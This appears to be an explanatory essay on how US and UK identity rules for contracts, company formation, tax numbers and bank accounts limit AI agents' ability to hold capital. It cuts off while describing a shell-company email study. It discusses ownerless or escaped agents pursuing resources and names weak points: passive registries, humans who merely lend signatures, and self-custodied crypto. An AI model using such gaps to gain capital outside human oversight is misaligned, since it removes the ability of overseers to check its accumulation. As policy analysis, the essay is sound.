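# Legal and financial identity requirements as barriers to AI agents acquiring capital

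## Why an AI agent needs a person behind its money

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, then plans and acts toward a goal, often with little supervision. Businesses are already experimenting with agents that pay invoices, trade and negotiate terms. But under the ordinary rules of contract, property, company registration and banking, an agent cannot hold capital in its own name. Capital here means money and other assets that a holder can keep and use productively, such as shares, land, machinery or a bank balance. The obstacles are identity requirements, meaning rules or practices that require an applicant to be, or to name, a human being or a recognised organisation.

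Banks check their customers' identities to detect money laundering and fraud, and tax offices want to know whom to bill. Lawmakers wrote most identity requirements for purposes like these, so any restraint they place on software is a side effect and may be uneven.

### Persons and principals

A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, including humans, companies and governments. According to Kurki's *Legal Personhood*, scholars most commonly understand legal persons as beings that hold rights, duties or both.

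Legal personhood has never applied to all humans and only humans. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that Roman law recognised only free male citizens as legal subjects and counted slaves as property. Personhood has also been extended to non-humans, including companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River, which gained it in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the river as an example. Legislators have had two different reasons for these extensions. They think some things, such as the river, deserve protection for their own sake. They treat companies as persons for convenience, so that many investors can own property, owe debts and answer lawsuits under a single name. The argument about AI and capital is almost entirely about convenience, so it doesn't require a view on whether software has feelings.

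A lender needs to know who owes the money. If the payments stop, the lender also needs someone to sue, and that someone must own assets from which a court can order payment. Without a person behind the loan, the lender has none of these. Similarly, a buyer needs to know that the seller is entitled to sell. According to Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, an AI system in the United States can manage assets but cannot own them, and it can enter a transaction but cannot be sued if the transaction collapses.

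Software therefore has to act for a principal, meaning a person who is bound by what an agent does on their behalf. The word "agent" causes some confusion here because it has an older legal meaning. In the common law, agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, explains that a program can be neither agent nor principal, because it cannot hold rights or obligations. Even a child can be an agent in this sense, and can bind an adult principal to a contract that the child could not make alone. A program is its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and the user bears the consequences when it malfunctions, even if nobody foresaw them.

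DeMott had in mind programs that transact within preset limits. The typewriter comparison is less certain to hold for software that negotiates, and Mondaq concedes that the approach becomes harder to apply when a system makes decisions that neither its user nor its developer anticipated. But the difficulty is in deciding which person should be held responsible for the act, and it does not make the software an owner.

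### From earnings to capital

Suppose an agent earns money by writing programs for customers, and the earnings are meant to become a lasting fund that buys servers and eventually a building. In the United States, the money would ordinarily go through five steps.

Contracts are one reason an AI agent needs a person behind its money. In an ordinary sale of services, nobody checks identity papers beforehand, and the other party's identity may not become a pressing question until somebody breaks the contract. But it can come up quickly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical startup whose agents license other firms' intellectual property, sign a non-disclosure agreement and go to court over data that a supplier never delivered. Each of these acts requires a party with legal standing.

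Software cannot take a customer's payment itself, as a human could, so the usual vehicle is a company, which comes into being when someone files a document with a state registry. How much a human must be involved depends on the type of company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because its internal rules come mostly from its operating agreement, a private contract that sets out who makes decisions.

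The company then needs a tax number, which for US businesses is the nine-digit Employer Identification Number (EIN) issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require the applicant to name a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a natural person. Another company could be named until the IRS changed its instructions, according to an older notice on JD Supra, a legal news service. The applicant also cannot name a nominee, a stand-in with little or no control over the assets, according to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*.

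Most banks and brokers ask for an EIN before they open an account, so the tax office normally has a human on file by the time the company applies for one. The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, a section of the US federal regulations, also requires the bank to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company (up to four people), plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The second requirement is more awkward for an AI-run business, because the company must name a human who manages it even if nobody owns as much as 25%, unless it falls under an exemption such as the one for companies with publicly registered securities.

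Finally, a company's name is generally enough to acquire property. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, considers a homeowner who sells her house to an LLC operated by a robot, and finds nothing in LLC law that would require the LLC to show her its operating agreement first.

The requirement for a human is strictest in the middle of the process, when a company gets a tax number and opens a bank account. Signing a contract or buying a house requires only a legal person, which may be a company. Once a company has its tax number and bank account, it can go on signing contracts and making purchases in its own name for years.

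### Who stands behind the agent

How much these steps matter depends on the agent's relation to its owner, and three cases need keeping apart.

In the simplest arrangement, an agent works openly for its owner. A firm might let an agent pay its suppliers and rebalance its investments. The firm has its own registration, tax number and bank account, and whatever the agent gains belongs to the firm. Identity requirements hardly slow this agent down, and they serve their intended purpose of showing whose money it is. The agent may still have great influence over capital it does not own.

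An agent may also run a company whose owners are passive or absent. The person named on the papers may have agreed to everything at the outset but no longer decides anything. Some proposals would formalize this arrangement. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs manage and identifiable humans own. Delaware has a draft bill for an AI-managed company, but according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), even this would require a member, either a human or another company, to put up the capital. Under present rules, an owner who signed once and went away may not qualify as the company's responsible party, which the IRS defines as someone who can, as a practical matter, direct the company's funds.

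The remaining case is an agent acting without any owner's consent. It may have escaped its developer's control, kept running after its owner died, or never had an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats such agents as failures and proposes a registry to catch them. An agent set up to act on its own behalf could not register, and one that lost its principal would lose its authority when its credentials expired. No such general registry exists today. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of an AI built to seek funding and pay its own server costs, which could outlive its creator. Such an agent has no principal whose name it can properly give to a tax office or a bank.

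The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, and an agent's legal position can change even if its software doesn't. An agent can start out working openly for its owner, end up running the business when the owner loses interest, and have no owner once that person dies.

### Why this matters for systems that seek resources

Writers on AI risk have long argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, since money, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. Arbel and colleagues add that an AI cannot run at all without computing power. A system that tried to gain resources by ordinary business methods would meet identity requirements early, when it first wanted an account to be paid into. How far it could get would then depend partly on how strong those requirements were. A requirement that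 brings in a human who understands the business and can refuse creates a point at which someone may stop each large accumulation, but it is little more than a formality if the human only lends a signature.

Identity requirements mainly hinder an AI agent from acquiring capital in the way lawful businesses do to grow. They do little against outright theft, and they do not stop an agent from misusing money its owner has entrusted to it.

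Opinions differ on how well the requirements guard that route. One view is that they force a human to be involved in every large acquisition of capital. This argument starts from the point, reported by Mondaq, that US law attributes every act of an AI agent to a human or a corporate actor. Since that actor could be a company, the argument also relies on the rules on tax numbers and bank accounts to show that a human must be involved.

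The opposing view is that existing company law already allows software to run a company. Bayern argues that an LLC can lawfully lose all its members and continue under an operating agreement that leaves decisions to a program. Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, has called for bans on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. This view conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that an agent needs a person behind its money, because Bayern addresses whether such a company can exist, own property and go to court, and his article doesn't cover the tax number or the bank account. Such a company could buy a house, but the purchase money usually comes from a bank.

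People also disagree about whether the barrier is worth keeping. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a draft law for a "non-human corporation" that would need no human shareholders. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recounts the exchange that followed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be left to hold accountable, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei answered that recognition would make such entities easier to govern, because authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. His answer assumes that the authorities could reach the assets.

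### Four tests of strength

Four narrower questions are more useful than asking whether identity requirements "work" in general, because a strict rule can be weakly enforced.

Delaware's requirement for human directors applies to corporations but not to LLCs. The federal rule on company accounts applies only to banks, brokers and a few other kinds of financial firm. No such firm is there to apply the rule when money is held in a self-custodied wallet, meaning a cryptocurrency address controlled by whoever holds its secret key.

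For most contracts, nobody checks beforehand who is behind a company. Banks do check when a company opens an account, but only in part. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) discusses changes proposed in November 2026 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. It reports that FinCEN distinguishes between verifying who an individual is and establishing that the individual really owns or controls the company. Banks must verify identity, but they may rely on what the customer tells them about ownership and control unless they know of facts that cast doubt on it. A bank can therefore be quite sure that a named person exists and have little idea whether that person runs the business. Banks also check less often since February 2026, when FinCEN stopped requiring them to repeat the check at every new account. It now happens mainly when a company opens its first account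 with each bank.

An EIN is free, and an eligible applicant can get one online in a single session, although the IRS issues no more than one per responsible party per day. The harder requirement is a person willing to put their name on the application. An established firm already employs such people, but for an agent with no owner, finding one could be most of the difficulty. The difficulty of getting one EIN is also a poor guide to how well the requirement would stop a system that can try many times.

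A rule that nobody enforces when a deal is made may still matter if a court can later undo the deal or take the money back. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* borrows a model from maritime law, under which authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue the ship itself. By analogy, a judgment against an ownerless AI could lead to the seizure of its operating funds. For that to happen, the funds would have to be found somewhere an official can freeze them, and somebody would have to bring the case. Bayern doubts that anyone would. The homeowner who sold to the robot's LLC has been paid, and he asks why she should get her house back and keep the money too.

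## Making contracts and owning property

People have long made contracts through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. Nobody on the owner's side has to know about the sale. The law on contracts made by software extends this reasoning, and the machine never becomes a party to the contract.

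### How software binds someone to a contract

In the United States, much of the relevant law comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text that states enact. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. Minnesota Statutes (2025) and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* have almost identical wording. Two such programs can form a contract between the parties using them even if no individual knew what the programs did or read the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a human, for instance when the human freely clicks a button that they have reason to know will complete the purchase. Minnesota's version adds that the ordinary law governing the contract determines its terms.

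Section 14 removes one possible objection to a contract, that no human looked at it, but doesn't give the program any standing of its own. The wording refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", so the programs must belong to parties that already exist. DeMott points out that UETA's definition of a person leaves out electronic agents, and that the official commentary describes them as tools of whoever uses them.

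Australia has a similar rule in section 15C of its Electronic Transactions Act. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a court needs evidence of the arrangement under which a system acted before it can tell whom the contract binds and within what limits.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, addressed the question of whom the contract binds in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Like UETA, the Model Law is a template and has no force until a legislature enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes the system's actions to a person, following any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system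 for that purpose".

That phrase is open to interpretation, so the guide lists factors that may help to identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action. The action is still attributed to the user if they didn't know about the individual steps the system took or didn't expect the outcome, although other rules, such as those on mistake, may still release them from the contract. The guide rules out attribution to the system itself, which it describes as a tool without legal personality.

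Businesses that regularly contract this way can settle such points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for them, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

US courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* for the law on principals and agents. It is a summary of the common law, not legislation, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government, or any organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A computer program does not meet this definition, so the Restatement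 treats it as an instrument of its user, as it does animals and inanimate objects, rather than as an agent or principal.

Treating the program as only a tool can bind the user more tightly than agency law would, because a human agent who exceeds their authority doesn't always bind the principal. DeMott describes a case in which a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man whose email address used the domain name of a firm called Recovery Express. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the railway company sued Recovery Express for the money. It lost because an email address alone doesn't show that its holder may buy railcars on the firm's behalf.

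A firm whose own purchasing program had placed the same order would have a weaker defence, because the program is a tool, like a fax machine, and the question of whether a tool had authority does not arise. DeMott also rejects comparing a malfunctioning program to an employee who commits a wrong while on a "frolic" of their own, for which the employer would not be liable.

Firms have already had to accept the consequences of promises made by their software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives two examples. Air Canada ended up liable after its customer-service software offered a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to give, and a company founder honoured the wrong prices that his AI tools had quoted to customers.

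Desai and Riedl nevertheless oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of harms to prevent, and they look to engineering for much of the prevention. Their main example is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. They argue that APIs can keep an AI agent within its authority, arguably better than the law constrains a human agent. This is a good reason to expect fewer unauthorized orders, but it doesn't determine who pays for those that are still placed.

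Powell argues the opposite, that autonomous systems should count as persons in agency law. The Restatement's comment on computer programs describes the position "at present", and Powell thinks its drafters had in mind simple programs that follow instructions in predictable settings. Powell believes that a system that can cope with unanticipated events is different and that its autonomy deserves moral recognition.

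The difference in capability is real, but it seems unlikely to satisfy the Restatement's test. A Delaware corporation can be a principal because Delaware law gives it the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. A legislature or a court would have to give a program that capacity, however autonomous the program became.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

Attributing a program's agreement to the person using it is harder to accept when two programs agree on terms that no sensible human would have agreed to. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price.

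Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and traded on it with a program that used prices from other exchanges to place orders. Quoine estimated that it accounted for around 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from other traders' orders. It couldn't do this if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

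On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. Six days later the exchange's systems calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The systems automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the going rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

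Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knew it. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened. The majority held that the contracts formed when one program accepted the other's offer, just as an insurer can be bound by a policy that its software issued without its knowledge. To assess the mistake, the majority asked whether Boonen, the programmer, wrote the software knowing, or when he ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The court would also have counted anything he learned between writing the software and the trades, because a trader who discovers a mistake shouldn't be able to profit by leaving the software running.

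The defence failed, and Quoine was in breach of contract for cancelling the trades. The majority refused to imagine what the traders would have said if they had met face to face. The traders had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have let a court set the trades aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

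It is unclear how far the ruling extends to present-day AI agents. The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Boonen's intentions were therefore a fair guide to what his software would do. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and its developers don't choose its answers one by one. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

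UNCITRAL considered a rule on this and decided to leave the matter to judges. The Model Law does offer countries an optional rule, article 8, for actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. The other side cannot rely on such an action if it knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. This rule also depends on what persons knew or could have expected. None of these approaches attributes knowledge to the program itself, so if an agent had no human behind it, a court would have nobody's state of mind to examine.

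### Who owes the rent on a server

Suppose an agent rents a server for a year at $1,000 a month by accepting a hosting company's standard terms online. The hosting company's legal position depends on whom the agent is acting for.

If the agent works openly for a firm, the firm owes the $12,000, even if nobody there read the terms. The hosting company can sue the firm for unpaid rent, and the firm can sue if the server never works. If the agent misread its instructions and rented a hundred servers, the firm would probably still have to pay, unless the hosting company knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. That would be hard to show, because many firms want a hundred servers.

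If the agent runs a company whose owner has stopped paying attention, the company owes the rent and can sue over a faulty server. The owner ordinarily doesn't owe anything personally, so the hosting company may win a lawsuit over the rent but be unable to collect because the agent's company has no money. If the agent signed up without mentioning its company, however, the hosting company could argue that the owner, who deployed the agent and benefits from the server, is the real user and owes the rent. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would require such a company to tell everyone it deals with what kind of entity it is, according to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* by The Innovation Attorney.

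If nobody consented to what the agent is doing, it is unclear whether anyone owes the server rent. The Model Law's fallback rule attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A developer whose agent has escaped may have deployed it originally, but no longer controls it and gets nothing from the server. If the agent's owner has died, the hosting company might try to recover the rent from the estate by arguing that the owner started the agent.

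Even finding the right person to accuse could be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who lets an AI system improve a slow internet connection. The FBI later visits the homeowner because the system had been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved were shut down months earlier, and nobody claims the one that approved the change. The hosting company could face the same problem, since it would have to find out which program accepted its terms before it could ask whose it was.

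If no person can be found, there is probably no contract, since a contract needs at least two parties. The hosting company then cannot sue anyone for the rent or be sued for breach.

The arrangement may still work, because a legal incapacity doesn't prevent a willing counterparty from performing. The hosting company can provide the server and the agent can pay every month for the full year. The company can respond to a missed payment by switching off the server, without going to court. But the agent has no remedy if the company stops performing. If it has paid for the whole year and the company switches off the server after a week, it can't sue. Powell notes that an article cited in the Restatement gives this inability to sue as one reason a program cannot be an agent.

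An agent with no access to a court can safely make only bargains that both sides complete at once or in small instalments. A seller's concern for its reputation might give the agent some protection, but a dishonest seller who could identify such customers could cheat them and treat everyone else well. This is a serious handicap for a system trying to build up capital, because loans, long leases and building projects all depend on promises that take years to carry out.

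### Registered property and property in hand

The parties to a contract can carry it out on goodwill alone, but ownership has to be enforceable against people who never agreed to anything, such as thieves, creditors and the tax authorities. Some kinds of property have an official register of owners, and others mostly don't.

Land registries, companies or their share registrars, vehicle licensing agencies and patent offices keep records of who owns land, shares, vehicles and patents, and a buyer normally wants to be listed. Some of these bodies check names more carefully than others. A county recorder in the United States, for example, generally files a deed that is in proper form without investigating the buyer.

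A clerk could mistakenly record a deed that names an AI program as the buyer, but this wouldn't make the program the owner. Under the common law, a deed to a buyer that isn't a legal person transfers nothing, so the seller would still own the property. Even if the program had paid, it couldn't sue to get the money back. A deed that names a company avoids this problem, even if a program makes the company's decisions.

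Cash, tools, gold and computer hardware usually have no such register. The law presumes that whoever possesses them owns them until someone proves a better claim. A machine can't benefit from this presumption just by holding things, because legal possession requires a person who controls the thing and intends to keep it. When a warehouse robot carries a box, the warehouse company possesses the box. By the same reasoning, whatever an agent acquires for its principal belongs to the principal.

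The result is less certain for goods that an agent holds while acting for no principal. The person who supplied them might claim them back, arguing that ownership never passed. Someone else might take them, and the agent could not sue for their return. The state might also claim them. In England ownerless property can pass to the Crown, and US state laws require banks and other firms to hand over assets that nobody has claimed for a number of years. The agent may be able to use the goods for a long time, but only until a person or the state objects.

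Cryptocurrency is the closest digital equivalent to cash in hand, because whoever has the secret key can spend the coins. Its legal status has been less settled than that of cash. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether bitcoin is the kind of property that someone can hold on trust for another.

### Inventions and works with no human author

Patents and copyrights raise a further problem, because the law may not grant them at all for work that an AI system makes by itself. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on inventions that he said his AI system DABUS had made by itself. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture made by another of his systems. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*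 (2025), a different appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in March 2026.

Thaler sought to own the patents and the copyright himself, and never asked the courts to recognise his machines as owners. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court held that his machine DABUS could not be an inventor, and rejected his argument that owning the machine entitled him to the inventions.

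The rulings therefore affect an AI agent's principal as much as the agent. If an agent writes a novel with no human contribution, the principal can sell copies but has no US copyright to stop others from doing the same. People who use AI as an aid can still qualify as authors or inventors if they contribute enough themselves.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some US states have passed laws to prevent software from becoming a legal person. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants and animals. The mention of water and land suggests that the legislators were also thinking of cases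 like New Zealand's Whanganui River, which is a legal person.

These laws change little for now, because no state treated a program as a legal person before them. Their main effect is to stop a court or an official from granting personhood without the legislature. Their wording doesn't cover a company that an AI system controls. Such a company is a legal person under ordinary company law, whoever makes its decisions.

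Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, as well as denying them personhood. This would prohibit a company from openly appointing an AI system as its manager. It is less clear whether the bill would apply to a company whose human manager always approves the software's recommendations, since the software would hold no office.

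## Registering a company and naming its owners

An AI agent would gain a lot from having a company, because a company can own a house or sue a supplier, whoever makes its decisions, and the agent cannot do these things itself. How easily an agent could get one depends largely on how closely anyone checks the humans behind new companies. In the United States, people form companies by filing with a state, and the states ask for very little.

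### Filing for an LLC

Delaware, where many US businesses register, has a typical process for forming an LLC. An organiser fills in and signs a short certificate of formation and pays a fee. The certificate gives the LLC's name, the address of its registered office in Delaware and the name of its registered agent. The organiser doesn't have to own or run the business, and is often an employee of a law firm or company-formation service whose role ends once the state accepts the certificate.

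The registered agent, a person or company with an address in the state, receives lawsuits and official letters for the LLC. Some firms do this for thousands of companies. Delaware requires each LLC to give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact. This contact can be an employee or someone appointed for the purpose, and may have no say in the business. The agent keeps the contact's details, which do not appear on the public certificate.

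An LLC's members own it, and its managers, if it has any, run it. Delaware doesn't require the certificate of formation to name either group, while Nevada requires the equivalent document to name the managers or, if there are none, the managing members. In both states, the operating agreement sets out who makes which decisions, and it doesn't have to be filed.

A clerk checks that the company's name is available, the required entries are there and the fee has arrived, but nobody compares the organiser's name with a passport. *Global Shell Games*, a study by Findley, Nielson and Sharman of how easily strangers can obtain companies, describes registries around the world as mostly passive archives that collect a narrow range of information. A Delaware organiser who knowingly signs a false certificate risks prosecution for perjury, but only if someone later has a reason to investigate and can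 find the signer.

An AI agent cannot properly act as an organiser, a registered agent or a member, but the filing office has no procedure for checking whether a human was involved. If no person was behind a certificate, a court might have to decide whether the certificate had created a company.

### The tax number

The EIN application is the first stage at which every new business must name a human, called the responsible party. The form also requires that person's Social Security number or individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the IRS gives to people who need a tax number but can't get a Social Security number. Someone ineligible for both writes "foreign" or "N/A".

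The IRS appears to check these entries more closely than a state checks a certificate of formation. Its online system requires the principal officer or owner to have a valid taxpayer number. According to guidance for IRS telephone staff, the system will not assign an EIN if the responsible party is dead, which suggests that it compares the entry with government records. The IRS has less to compare when a foreign applicant has no US taxpayer number, but businesses based abroad can't use the online system and have to apply by telephone, fax or post. Applications take about four business days by fax and about four weeks by post.

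As at a bank, these checks are better evidence that the named person exists than that the person controls the company, because the form requires no proof of control. The IRS relies on the applicant to answer honestly, under threat of penalties for false information. It can also pass the information to the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies, so the name may help an investigator years later.

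The IRS accepts that a nominee may handle the state filing, but the company must identify its real responsible party before it applies for an EIN and report any change within 60 days. If the owner of an AI-run LLC dies, the company should therefore name another human who controls its money, but there may be no human left who knows about this duty. The form also requires an LLC to state how many members it has, which would be difficult for one whose members had all left after formation.

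When the stricter rule came in, *EIN Kleine Komplikation* (2019), by the law firm Nossaman, warned that it could seriously delay new companies, especially those set up by people outside the United States. Nossaman said the rule was meant to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities". It is probably the strictest requirement an AI-run company would face before it reached a bank.

### Directors and managers

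The type of company determines whether a human must run it. According to Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, US law requires the managers of corporations to be natural persons but lets other legal persons manage other firms. One company can therefore manage an LLC, and a second company can manage the first. The law on LLCs doesn't require this chain to end with a human manager, however long it is.

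A program still can't itself be an LLC's manager. Rhee would change this for AI systems that become self-aware and able to act on their own. He thinks the law could then recognise them as persons and let them manage private, noncorporate firms, and that this would create more value than using them as tools. He would keep them off the boards of corporations, which have always been more consequential and can do more harm to outsiders. His conditions include federal registration, enough capital to justify limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager.

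In practice, the two forms differ in who can be held to account. A corporation's directors owe it duties of care and loyalty, and its shareholders can sue a director who breaches these duties. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement reduce or remove them, apart from a basic obligation of good faith. Delaware corporations also file an annual report that names their directors, whereas LLCs file no annual report and just pay a flat annual tax.

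The rule on directors requires only that they be human. The state doesn't check whether they read board papers or ever vote against a proposal. Someone who approves everything a program recommends may be breaching their duties, but is still a director. The rule gives shareholders and courts a human to hold responsible. That gives the director a reason to pay attention, but a weaker one if they have nothing to lose.

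### Identity verification in the UK

Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, every company must have at least one director who is a natural person aged 16 or over. The other directors can be companies. The registry now checks directors' identities. A company must also identify its "people with significant control", who include anyone holding more than 25% of the shares or votes and anyone who can appoint or remove most of the board.

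For years Companies House, the UK registry, accepted these names largely without checking them. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it power to question and reject suspicious filings, and introduced identity verification. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they can be registered. Directors and controlling owners already on the register had to do so by staggered deadlines over the following year. Companies House expected six to seven million people to need verification.

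Most people can verify their identity online, using software that compares their face with the photograph in a passport or driving licence. They can also use an accountant, solicitor or formation agent authorised by Companies House. Each person then receives a personal code that links them to every company in which they hold a role. If a director acts without being verified, both the director and the company commit an offence.

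Companies House's identity verification is a much more serious obstacle for an AI agent than a Delaware certificate. The company needs a living person with identity documents who is willing to be on a public register. Each director's personal code should also make it easier to notice when one person is a director of hundreds of companies. But Companies House verifies who the director is and doesn't check whether the director makes the decisions. A company can also report that nobody has significant control over it, though it must still have a human director.

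The reform also bears on an old argument about who should check the identities of company owners. Findley and colleagues considered police investigations, registries, and the firms that sell companies, and rejected the first two. Police powers stop at national borders, and investigators cannot recover an owner's name if nobody recorded it. Findley and colleagues knew of only one registry, in Jersey, that held information on beneficial owners, and doubted that many others had the capacity or desire to do the same. Companies House has shown that a large registry can at least check identities, although it is too early to tell how much crime this will prevent.

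### Ownership reporting in the United States

For a short time the United States also had a national system for recording who owned or controlled its companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted on 1 January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, meaning the individuals who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Each report included a date of birth, an address and the number of an identity document. In its guidance, FinCEN assumed that every company would have at least one individual in substantial control, so an AI-run LLC with no such person would have had nobody to report.

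Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the ownership reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Courts blocked it in late 2024 and early 2025, and on 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against US citizens or domestic companies. On 26 March, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, less than 0.1% of the number originally covered.

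The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presented the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. Foreign companies still covered must report their foreign owners but not their American ones. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already reported. A separate rule still requires banks to ask about the owners of new corporate customers.

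On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon to challenge the exemption. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, they argue that Congress never authorised FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies the Act covered, that the agency failed to explain its change of position, and that deleting the records would be unlawful. The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if reports from them would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement, so the dispute is partly about whether that power extends to exempting almost every company.

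Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have brought a separate case in Washington. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that about 15 million records are at stake. The prosecutors argue that the police can't predict which companies they will need to investigate, so the information has to be collected beforehand. This argument applies well to a company run by an AI agent, which might attract no attention until its owner had disappeared.

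When the states sued, neither lawsuit had restored companies' duty to report their owners. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemptions stay in force while the case proceeds, and that it was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting records. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) gives February 2027 as the deadline for deleting them. If the states win after that date, companies may have to report again, but FinCEN would have to rebuild most of its database.

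Businesses have also challenged the Act itself as unconstitutional. A federal appeals court upheld it on 16 December 2025 (Wyrick Robbins, *The Corporate Transparency Act*), and the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their petition was still pending in mid-2026 (Thomson Reuters, *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up*). A group of states supporting Supreme Court review warned that a new administration or a single court decision could bring back the full reporting duty.

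### Asking for a company by email

Without a national register of owners, the firms that set up companies are the most likely to ask who a customer is. Under international standards, they have long been expected to do so. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that authorities can find out who owns and controls a company. The best evidence of what happened in practice comes from the experiment Findley and colleagues reported in 2012.

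Researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries, including 1,785 firms in the United States. In each email, the supposed consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need, and mentioned wanting lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality. The researchers sent a second email if a firm didn't reply within about a week, and asked again if a reply didn't list the required documents.

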